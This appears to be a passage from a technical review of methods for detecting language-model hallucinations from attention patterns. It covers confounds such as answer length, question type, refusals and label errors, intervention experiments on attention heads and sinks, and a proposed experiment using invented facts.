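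It is useful to check whether an attention measure still correlates with length when correctness is held constant, but it is as important to check whether it still predicts errors when length is held constant. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.5 with error and 0.3 with length, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with error. Holding correctness constant leaves a correlation of 0.07 between the measure and length. Holding length constant leaves 0.42 between the measure and error, so this measure would pass both tests. However, partial correlation removes only linear effects, and the entropy of a head that attends evenly grows roughly with the logarithm of length. Grouping examples by length can handle such nonlinear effects, but each group has fewer examples than the full sample.

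First-token confidence also has the advantage that the model computes it before generating the rest of the answer. An attention measure taken at the same point could not grow with the length of the answer, though it could still vary with the length of the prompt.

Researchers can also change what counts as an error, for example by requiring that at least 10 per cent of a response's tokens be unsupported. In RAGTruth, this requirement cut the number of Llama-2-13B responses counted as bad from 1,110 to 479. The scoring method also affected which detectors did well in a study by Agnimo and colleagues. When they asked only whether a Mistral response contained an error, detectors that were good at finding contradictions of the source were also good at finding baseless additions, and the rank correlation between PRRs for the two error types was 0.92. When they scored responses by the share of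 the text affected, the correlation was −0.56.

Comparing only answers of equal length can discard real signal, because length may partly result from error. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that a model that has made a mistake may elaborate to keep its text coherent, and that one mistake can lead to others. A company that only wants to catch errors has no reason to ignore length, but it can count tokens without reading attention weights.

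### Question type and topic

A detector can also do well by recognising which kinds of question a model often gets wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions about birth years, of which the model gets 80 wrong, and 100 about capital cities, of which it gets 20 wrong. A detector that scores every birth-year question 0.9 and every capital question 0.1 has an overall AUROC of 0.80. Within each type its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every answer of that type the same score. A detector based on attention could easily do this, since differently worded questions produce different attention patterns.

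The control is to report the AUROC within each type of question. A stricter version samples several answers to the same question and compares the right ones with the wrong ones. This holds the topic, wording and fame of the subject constant, so a detector that uses only the question would score 0.5. But it leaves out every question that the model always gets wrong, so it can't show whether the detector catches consistent errors.

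Shuffling the labels is also useful. If researchers shuffle "right" and "wrong" across the whole training set, a probe should score about 0.5 on new questions. A higher score would point to a flaw in the test, such as the same questions appearing in both the training and test sets. This shuffle would not expose the birth-year problem, because it also removes the difference in error rates between topics. If researchers shuffle the labels only within each type of question, a probe can still learn that birth years are hard, and in the example it would score about 0.80. An attention probe trained on the true labels would have to beat that figure.

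Shuffling the labels can also show how much of a score comes from picking the best of many options. Sriramanan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.72 for the Attention Score in the best of 32 layers. If the labels were random and the layers independent, the best layer would score about 0.57 on average, so picking the best layer inflated the result but doesn't explain it.

Testing a probe on a new domain is a stricter check of whether it has learned about topics. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (*Actionable Hallucination Detection*, 2026) studied models that operate software for a user, for example to book a flight. They counted a detail, such as a date, as an error if the user had never given it. A probe on the internal vectors of Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.78 on familiar kinds of scenario and 0.62 on scenarios from another dataset. For a Llama-based model, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.51.

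Topics the probe had memorised may not explain the whole drop. Detection using the entropy of Qwen's next-token probabilities, which requires no training on labelled examples, also fell from 0.67 to 0.49 on the same new scenarios. The errors there may have been harder for any simple method to detect. Researchers therefore need an untrained detector alongside the probe to interpret such a drop.

### Format, split words, refusals and label errors

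Right and wrong answers can also differ in format. When *The Illusion of Progress* added five sample answers to the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 7.8 to 20.9 per cent when measured by word overlap, but fell slightly, from 39.0 to 35.8 per cent, when measured by the judge's labels. The samples mainly changed how the model worded its answers. Attention would change with the wording too, so a study should keep the format fixed and measure attention at the same point in every answer.

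A pattern can be very consistent and still have little to do with correctness. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took a model's internal vector for a question with its correct answer, subtracted the vector for the question alone, and averaged the differences over 50 questions. When they used this direction to choose answers to four-option science questions, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy was 27.6 per cent, close to chance, apparently because the direction mostly reflected the presence of any answer. Subtracting the vectors for wrong answers instead raised accuracy to 66.5 per cent, although the resulting direction was less consistent across questions. Attention studies should likewise compare right answers with wrong ones of the same form.

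Rare names cause a different problem, because models tend to split them into more tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its attention to a person's name. If the name is one token, that token has a weight of 0.3, but if the attention is split equally over three tokens, each has a weight of only 0.1. The SAT Probe uses the largest weight on any token of the name, so it would record a lower value for the three-token name even though the head attends to both names equally. Models also know less about people with rare names, so the lower value would predict errors. Adding up the weights over the whole name removes this artefact. Matching names by their number of tokens and by how common they are is safer, since splitting a word can affect attention in other ways.

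Refusals can inflate a detector's score if researchers count them as errors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open when the prompt included sample answers. These refusals made up about 27 per cent of its supposed errors. A refusal is usually easy to recognise from its wording, and flagging one has no practical use because the reply already admits ignorance. But excluding refusals removes what are often the clearest cases of missing knowledge, so it is best to report results with and without them.

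Even deciding what counts as a refusal can be difficult. Agnimo and colleagues excluded 233 of Llama-2-7B's 2,000 answers on PreciseWikiQA as refusals or as impossible to verify when they used one judge model, and 511 when they used another.

Other label errors may raise or lower a detector's score. If a share $a$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, a share $b$ of those labelled right are really wrong, and these mistakes are random, then

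$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

If 10 per cent of the labels in each group were wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would appear to have 0.78. Random mistakes make a good detector look worse, but mistakes that depend on something the detector also measures can make it look better, as happened with word overlap and length. A hand check of the labels should therefore estimate the error rate separately for short and long answers, and ideally for each type of question.

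Using a second judge is a cheaper check than human review. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced their judge, the ranking of the detectors barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.91. Yet the two judges gave the same label to only 72 per cent of Mistral's long answers. Two judges can therefore produce similar detector rankings even when they often disagree about which answers are wrong. They can also share a bias, so their agreement doesn't replace human review.

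### What attention adds to output probability

A single baseline can include many of these confounds. Before training a probe on attention, researchers can train one on only subject popularity and surface features, such as the lengths of the prompt and answer, the type of question, the number of tokens in the name and whether the reply is a refusal. If the attention probe does no better, there is little reason to think it has found anything inside the model.

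The baseline should also include output probability. A model already computes a probability for every token it writes, so this measure of uncertainty requires almost no extra computation. If an attention measure adds nothing to it, a practical system doesn't need the attention measure. When a model is uncertain whether the answer is Honolulu or Chicago, its next-token probabilities will usually show this, and an attention measure that only rises and falls with them is measuring the same predictive uncertainty. Evidence of missing knowledge that the probabilities don't reveal would be more interesting, because it might help to catch confident errors.

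A suitable test fits two models to the same training questions and compares them on new ones. The larger model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 U + \beta_2 \ln n + \beta_3 Z + \gamma A,$$

where $U$ is a measure of predictive uncertainty, $n$ is the length of the answer, $Z$ stands for the other surface features and $A$ is the attention measure. The smaller model leaves out $\gamma A$. The difference between their AUROCs is what attention adds. Researchers can recompute it on many random resamples of the test questions to see whether it is larger than chance variation.

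Gabriel and Wang ran a simpler test of this kind, without attention. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, and agreement between the original answer and ten further sampled answers had an average of 0.793. Combining the two raised the average AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. The two signals had an average correlation of 0.67, so they carried much of the same information.

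The published evidence for attention is more limited and suggests mostly small gains. In the SAT Probe tests on the largest Llama-2 model, combining attention with the answer's probability raised AUROC by 0 to 0.05 over probability alone on five of the seven kinds of question. The gains were larger for citizenship (0.12) and mother tongue (0.15), but those gains might disappear if the baseline included features of the person's name.

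RAUQ's advantage over perplexity, which answer length may partly explain, was also small in tests by Agnimo and colleagues. Its AUROC was within 0.01 of perplexity's on three datasets and 0.04 higher on PreciseWikiQA. Both methods scored below chance on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal, so adding attention in this form didn't correct the score where the probabilities were misleading.

Internal vectors do better on the analogous question. Armstrong and colleagues used their improved direction to classify single question-answer pairs as correct or incorrect. It had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's log-probability. A detector that combined the two could always ignore the log-probability, so adding the vectors must be able to raise the AUROC by at least 0.115 on this test. The model's internal state evidently contains information about correctness that the log-probability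 misses.

It is unclear how general that information is. A direction learned from science questions also worked on related subjects in another exam-style dataset, but not on TruthfulQA. In two of the models, the directions for science questions, subject knowledge and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models represent several separate kinds of correctness. Alternatively, each direction may partly reflect how the writers of that dataset phrased their wrong options. A baseline that uses surface features could test this.

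The result doesn't automatically apply to attention. Heads compute their attention weights from the internal vectors, but each head uses only part of the information in them. The feedforward blocks can also add information about an answer that doesn't affect any later head's attention weights.

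## Experiments that change knowledge, uncertainty or attention one at a time

Suppose weak attention to a person's name still predicts wrong answers after researchers control for answer length, question type, popularity and output probability. This could happen because not knowing the fact weakens the model's attention, because some unmeasured feature of the name affects both the attention and the answers, or because weak attention during training kept the model from learning the fact. Statistical controls remove only the influence of measured factors, and they can't show which of two correlated things caused the other.

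Experiments can change knowledge, uncertainty or attention one at a time because the researcher decides what the model learns or where a head attends. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses and interventions as the way to test them.

### Teaching a model invented facts

Researchers can vary knowledge alone by inventing a person, recording a model's attention on "Lena Marrow lives in", teaching the model where she lives, and recording its attention on the same prompt again. Training can also change attention in other ways, so a second copy of the model should get the same amount of training on unrelated facts. The model can't have seen invented facts before, which is why *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) used them. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan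 and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made documents and questions about fictional events.

Nobody seems to have published exactly this comparison. Two studies come close, and they disagree.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people. The model developed strong attention to people's names before it learned facts about individuals. This attention kept rising during a long stretch of training in which the model predicted birthplaces and employers no better than if it had learned only how common each answer was.

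The researchers then trained the finished model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps it lost much of its accuracy on the original people, but its attention patterns barely changed on either the old or the new biographies. A toy network with no attention forgot in a similar way, which suggests the damage was in the feedforward blocks. This is the best available evidence that a model can gain and lose facts without much change in attention. However, the model was tiny, and the researchers didn't train a copy on unrelated facts. They also averaged over heads, so they could have missed a change in one or two.

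Zucchet and colleagues also found that attention affects learning. They trained models from scratch but made them use the attention patterns of an already trained model. When the patterns came from late in that model's training, the new models skipped the long stretch without progress. A correlation between attention and knowledge may therefore arise partly because models learn more about the names they attend to.

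Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They first trained the model on facts about invented people, such as what Darreus Hsiao studied, and then trained copies of it to answer questions. One copy was trained only on questions about people from the first stage. For the other copies, they replaced all the questions of one type with questions about people who were new to the model. They tested every copy on a separate group of people from the first stage.

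Training the model on new people cut its accuracy on questions of the same type by more than half and weakened its attention to the names. Adding a few familiar facts late in training restored the attention and much of the accuracy. Those facts weren't about the people in the test, so the model had probably kept many of the test facts, and its weak attention was a sign of disrupted recall more than of missing knowledge.

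The two studies used different models, training texts and question formats, so it is unclear why attention changed in only one of them. Dang and colleagues also varied the model's practice material, but not whether the model had ever learned the fact in the question.

The full comparison also needs checks for side effects. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as a model learned new facts, but stayed level when it trained only on facts it had already learned. *The Future of Facts* (2026) checked whether invented answers turned up in response to real questions, such as what disease penicillin cures, and found that they mostly did not. *Believe It or Not* (2025) warns that a probe may detect a taught fact from traces of the synthetic text used to teach it. The control copy should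 therefore learn its unrelated facts from the same kind of text.

### Changing recognition without changing knowledge

Steering can change whether a model treats a name as familiar without changing its stored facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering Gemma 2 2B towards "familiar" increased attention to names, while steering it towards "unfamiliar" reduced that attention, even for known subjects. They compared both effects with that of a random vector of the same length. Steering towards "unfamiliar" also made the chat version of the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Attention to a name can therefore drop, and the model can refuse to answer, even when the relevant facts are stored.

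A signal can also distinguish real subjects from invented ones without controlling the answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with questions about 50 real subjects and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. The output of a single attention head in layer 9 separated the two groups perfectly. But steering the model along the direction that best separated its internal vectors for the two groups made it refuse less often and make up more answers. Amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times didn't change its refusals.

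The last result seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues, but the depth of the intervention may explain the difference. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22. This can't affect two of the main heads that Ferrando and colleagues identified as extracting facts, because those heads are in layers 18 and 20.

### Stating the odds

Researchers can vary predictive uncertainty without withholding knowledge from the model by stating the odds in the prompt. For example, a bag holds ten balls, and the model must complete "Lena draws one ball, and its colour is". With five red and five blue balls, the correct entropy is 1 bit. With nine of one colour and one of the other, it is 0.47 bits. The wording and length stay the same, and swapping the colours controls for any preference between the words. Researchers would also need to check the model's next-token probabilities, because these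 may not match the stated odds.

If a head's attention differed between the two cases, the head would be responding to predictive uncertainty or to the numbers themselves. If its attention changed for unknown people but not for the balls, predictive uncertainty alone would be a poor explanation.

No one seems to have run this test on the attention of a large language model. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) comes closest, with small transformers trained on tasks whose correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. The models' entropy stayed within a fraction of a bit of the correct value. Removing heads one at a time showed that one head in the first layer was especially important for this accuracy, while many later heads were partly redundant. These removals show which heads the models needed to get their uncertainty right, but not whether those heads' attention weights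 rose or fell with uncertainty.

### Changing only the surface

A difference in attention between "Norlandia" and "Norway" may come from unusual tokens rather than from the model's knowledge. Galeone and colleagues could tell invented subjects from real ones with 83 per cent accuracy using only the length of the name's input vector, before the model had done any computation. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing all the names, matching them for number of tokens, and choosing at random which people the model will learn about.

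Ran-Milo and colleagues' work on GPT-2 is a useful model for controlling for length and position. They cut all 300 test texts to exactly 40 tokens and measured attention to the first token only from the second half of each text, since early positions have few other tokens to attend to. They also matched their controls closely. Zeroing three selected columns of each head's key matrix left 65 per cent of the sink's strength, whereas zeroing three random columns left all of it.

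These experiments changed the sink without changing the question or adding any facts, so a weaker or stronger sink doesn't necessarily reflect what a model knows. They didn't measure whether answers became worse. A similar test of an error detector would be easy to run. It would add a neutral sentence before the question or remove the start token, then check whether the detector's score changes as much as it differs between right and wrong answers.

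### Changing the attention weights

None of these experiments shows what an attention weight does to the answer. For that, researchers have to change the weight. Attention knockout sets a token's score to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero and the others grow to fill the gap. To sharpen or flatten a head, they can multiply all its scores by a number $\beta$, which changes the weights to

$$a'_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j}^{\beta}}{\sum_m a_{i,m}^{\beta}}.$$

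Values above 1 sharpen the pattern, values below 1 flatten it, and 0 makes it uniform. To raise one weight, they can add a constant to that token's score. In the last row of the four-token example, these changes give:

| Change | start | Obama | born | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Block the start token | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpen ($\beta = 2$) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
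| Flatten ($\beta = 0.5$) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Make uniform ($\beta = 0$) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Add 1.35 to the score of "Obama" | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Changing one attention weight changes the others, so a different answer after blocking the start token wouldn't prove that the answer depended on that token's content. Setting the start token's value vector to zero while leaving the weights alone would test that. Sharpening has a similar problem in a head with a strong sink, because most of the extra attention goes to the sink. A cleaner test would hold the start token's weight at 0.50 and sharpen only the other weights.

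Geva and colleagues used knockout to trace recall, and Cheang and colleagues used it to sort errors. Both blocked attention in many heads at once, so their results don't show what a moderate drop in one head would do. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) forced uniform attention in all heads together and in one head at a time. The effects were in the same direction but generally weaker for single heads. No one appears to have sharpened or flattened attention in the heads that error detectors rely on and measured the effect on accuracy in language models.

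### Heads and sinks linked to errors

Some of the clearest results come from vision-language models. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) identified attention heads that seemed to drive hallucinations when text and image conflict, and others that seemed to resist them. In five models, removing the driving heads lowered the hallucination rate on 500 new cases, and removing the resisting heads raised it. Removing the same number of random heads made little difference. This is good evidence that particular heads contribute to errors. But because the researchers removed the heads' whole output, the result doesn't show that the heads' attention weights caused the errors or reflected uncertainty.

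Researchers have also developed many ways to intervene on sinks. *BOS Summary* (2026) distinguishes between methods that change how much attention the sink receives and methods that change the information it carries, for example by adding some from the context. If either kind of method improved answers, that would show that the sink affects the output, but not that its strength is related to missing knowledge.

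*SAGE* (2026) intervenes when a vision-language model writes a sink token, often a punctuation mark, because errors tend to appear within the next five tokens. That pattern needs a baseline, because if punctuation comes every ten tokens, about half of all words, right or wrong, fall within five tokens after a mark.

Models without strong sinks can be used to test whether a model needs them. The tiny models that Rizwan and colleagues trained retrieved values about equally well with and without a strong sink. But their accuracy was only 32 to 33 per cent, and choosing a value from the text at random would score 25 per cent, so there was little successful retrieval for a sink to affect. The gated model of Qiu and colleagues is better evidence that a model can do without strong sinks, since it predicted text slightly better than the ungated version.

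A useful next step would be to train the same sink-based error detector on gated and ungated versions of one model. If it worked equally well on both, its signal would be very unlikely to come from strong sinks. This comparison doesn't seem to have been published. It would require care, because a model can also assign unused attention to an extra term in the softmax denominator, where a token-based measure would miss it. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) had to use a different sink measure for GPT-OSS.

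### Controls for interventions

It is easy to make mistakes when intervening on attention heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found code that was supposed to remove one head from GPT-2 but instead set part of the attention block's final output to zero, after the block had already mixed all the heads together. The estimated effects had almost no correlation (0.06) with those from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

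Huang then tested the corrected method on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. GPT-2 got 99.5 per cent of these right but none of the arithmetic questions in a comparison task, so its accuracy on arithmetic could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall on both tasks.

The five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples also had large effects on the other half. Removing one of them typically reduced the correct word's probability to about 66% of its original value, compared with 97% for random heads and 95% for random heads from the same layers. It matters that heads are tested on examples that weren't used to choose them, because the best of 144 heads will look important partly by luck. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) separates the two sets more strictly,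 choosing heads with images and questions entirely different from those in the test.

But Huang's heads may support many kinds of task. Removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly larger than when random heads were removed, and it shrank in a bigger run. Claims about errors or missing knowledge also need a comparison with control heads. Researchers can choose controls whose removal raises the model's loss on ordinary text by the same amount as removing the suspect heads. If removing the suspect heads changes factual accuracy more than removing the controls does, loss of fluency is an unlikely explanation.

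Control heads should also have attention patterns similar to those of the head being tested. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that many of the heads whose removal did the most damage were sink heads. A head suspected of resting its attention on the start token should therefore be compared with heads that do so about as often.

Varying the size of an intervention can also help, because an effect that grows steadily with it is more convincing than one that appears at a single setting. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) removed increasing numbers of heads, up to half of the model's heads, and compared each step with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. But the lack of a steady increase doesn't always refute a causal claim. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that fully removing certain heads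 made a model comply less with harmful requests, while halving or doubling their output had weak and inconsistent effects.

### Abnormal states and compensation

The 2019 objection to artificial attention weights also applies to removing heads. A head's output is rarely exactly zero in normal use, so removing it may cause errors just because later layers can't handle the unusual input. Replacing the head's attention with its average pattern is less disruptive, and *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found that this gave the same result as uniform attention. Copying the pattern from another real prompt is better still, although it may not fit the rest of the computation. If several replacements give the same result, that result is less likely to be due to abnormal input to later layers.

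Conversely, other heads may compensate for the one removed. If three heads each carry enough information about a person's home city, removing any one of them may change nothing. A null result for one head is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part. Removing heads in groups helps, but removing larger groups also does more general damage, so the fluency controls become more important.

### Which components carry an estimate of knowledge

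Few studies have applied these methods directly to a model's estimate of whether it knows an answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (*SCIURus*, NAACL 2025) did so for eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share of correct answers. They then tested whether damaging the model changed the probe's estimate and the model's answers in the same way.

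In causal tracing, they ran each question normally, then replaced the subject's input vectors with zeros. Finally, they repeated the damaged run but restored the original internal vector at one location. If restoring a location brought the probe's estimate halfway back to normal, they predicted that it would also bring the correct answer's probability halfway back:

$$\frac{\hat m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{damaged}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{damaged}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

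Here $m$ is the probability of the correct answer and $p$ is the probe's estimate. For most questions, this prediction explained more than 60 per cent of the variation between locations. The important locations were mostly the subject's tokens in early layers and the last token in later ones, which is similar to Geva and colleagues' account of recall.

The researchers also set the output of whole attention or feedforward blocks to zero. When they removed one block at a time, changes in the probe's estimate explained a median of 33 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Because other blocks may compensate for a missing one, they also removed blocks at random, each with a probability of 20 per cent, and used regression to estimate each block's effect. The estimated effects on accuracy and on the probe were again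 correlated.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that models estimate their own knowledge with largely the same components that produce the answer. The evidence supports shared locations, but some overlap is likely because the probe was trained to predict correctness from the last layer. Anything that destroys information about the subject will therefore tend to lower both the probe's estimate and the model's accuracy. The causal-tracing test also left out questions on which the model gave the right answer a probability of 5 per cent or less, and therefore most confident errors.

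In the study, information about the answer and information about uncertainty often reached the last token through attention in different layers. In one example, restoring the token "Google" in a question about who owns Google Street View increased the probe's confidence but made the correct answer less likely. The study did not test individual heads or measure their attention weights, so it is not evidence for or against an uncertainty-aware head.

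### A test of whether a head rests when a fact is missing

The claim that a head attends to the start token when the model lacks a fact is specific enough to test. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* gives a similar interpretation, describing sinks as a sign that the model has shifted from using its input to relying on prior expectations.

An experiment could use two copies of one model and 800 invented people, whose names all have the same number of tokens, assigned at random to groups A, B, C and D. Copy 1 learns the home cities of group A and the employers of group B, while copy 2 learns the employers of group A and the home cities of group B. Both copies learn two home cities for everyone in group C, each mentioned equally often, and neither sees the names in group D. The training text states these facts using the same varied set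 of sentence patterns and is mixed with ordinary text to limit forgetting.

Each test prompt stops just before the city, as in "Lena Marrow lives in", and uses wording that the copies did not see in training. Before and after training, the researchers record five values at the prompt's last token: the head's attention to the start token, its attention to the name, the length of its output vector, the entropy of the next-token distribution and the probability of the right city. They use half of the people in each group to choose candidate heads and the other half to test those heads.

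If $\bar a_{A,1}$ is the average weight on the start token for group A in copy 1, the effect of the missing fact is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\bar a_{A,2} - \bar a_{A,1}) + (\bar a_{B,1} - \bar a_{B,2})\big].$$

Suppose group A averages 0.50 in copy 1 and 0.70 in copy 2, and group B averages 0.76 in copy 1 and 0.56 in copy 2. Then $E$ is 0.20. Each name is tested in one copy that has learned its home city and one that hasn't, so general differences between the groups or between the copies cancel out. The names in both groups are also familiar to both copies.

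Groups C and D separate the claim from its main rivals. The table shows how much attention the start token should get if the head responds to only one thing:

| What the copy learned about the person | Missing fact | Unfamiliar name | Predictive uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home city | Low | Low | Low |
| Employer only | High | Low | High |
| Two home cities | Low | Low | High |
| Nothing | High | High | High |

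The last column assumes that a copy spreads its probabilities across cities when it hasn't learned a person's home city. Zucchet and colleagues found that models can be overconfident about people they have never seen, so the experimenter has to check that assumption against the recorded entropy.

Researchers should fix the thresholds in advance, as Rizwan and colleagues did for their planned tests of larger models. For example, the claim would gain support if $E$ were at least 0.10 on the test people, exceeded the effect in 95 per cent of control heads with similar sinks, and recurred in several independently trained pairs of copies. Results for people with two home cities would also have to resemble those for people with one. The claim would fail for that head if $E$ were reliably below 0.03. An equally large rise for people with two home cities would suggest predictive uncertainty instead,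 and a rise only for group D would suggest unfamiliar names. Anything in between would be inconclusive.

Existing results don't clearly favour one outcome. Zucchet and colleagues' stable attention patterns suggest that $E$ would be small, while Ferrando and colleagues' steering results suggest that the head would react to unfamiliar names. The models may differ because every name in the training data for Zucchet and colleagues' small model came with facts to learn, so training did little to teach it to treat any name as having no facts to recall.

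A final step would test whether resting affects the answer. The researchers would take the copy that has learned Lena's home city and raise the head's weight on the start token in several steps, up to its level in the other copy. If the right city became steadily less likely, and the drop was larger than with control heads, resting could contribute to errors. They would then move the same amount of attention back to her name in the copy that hasn't learned the city. This should not produce the right city, because that copy has no stored fact to extract. The resting head would then indicate that the fact is missing without causing the wrong answer.
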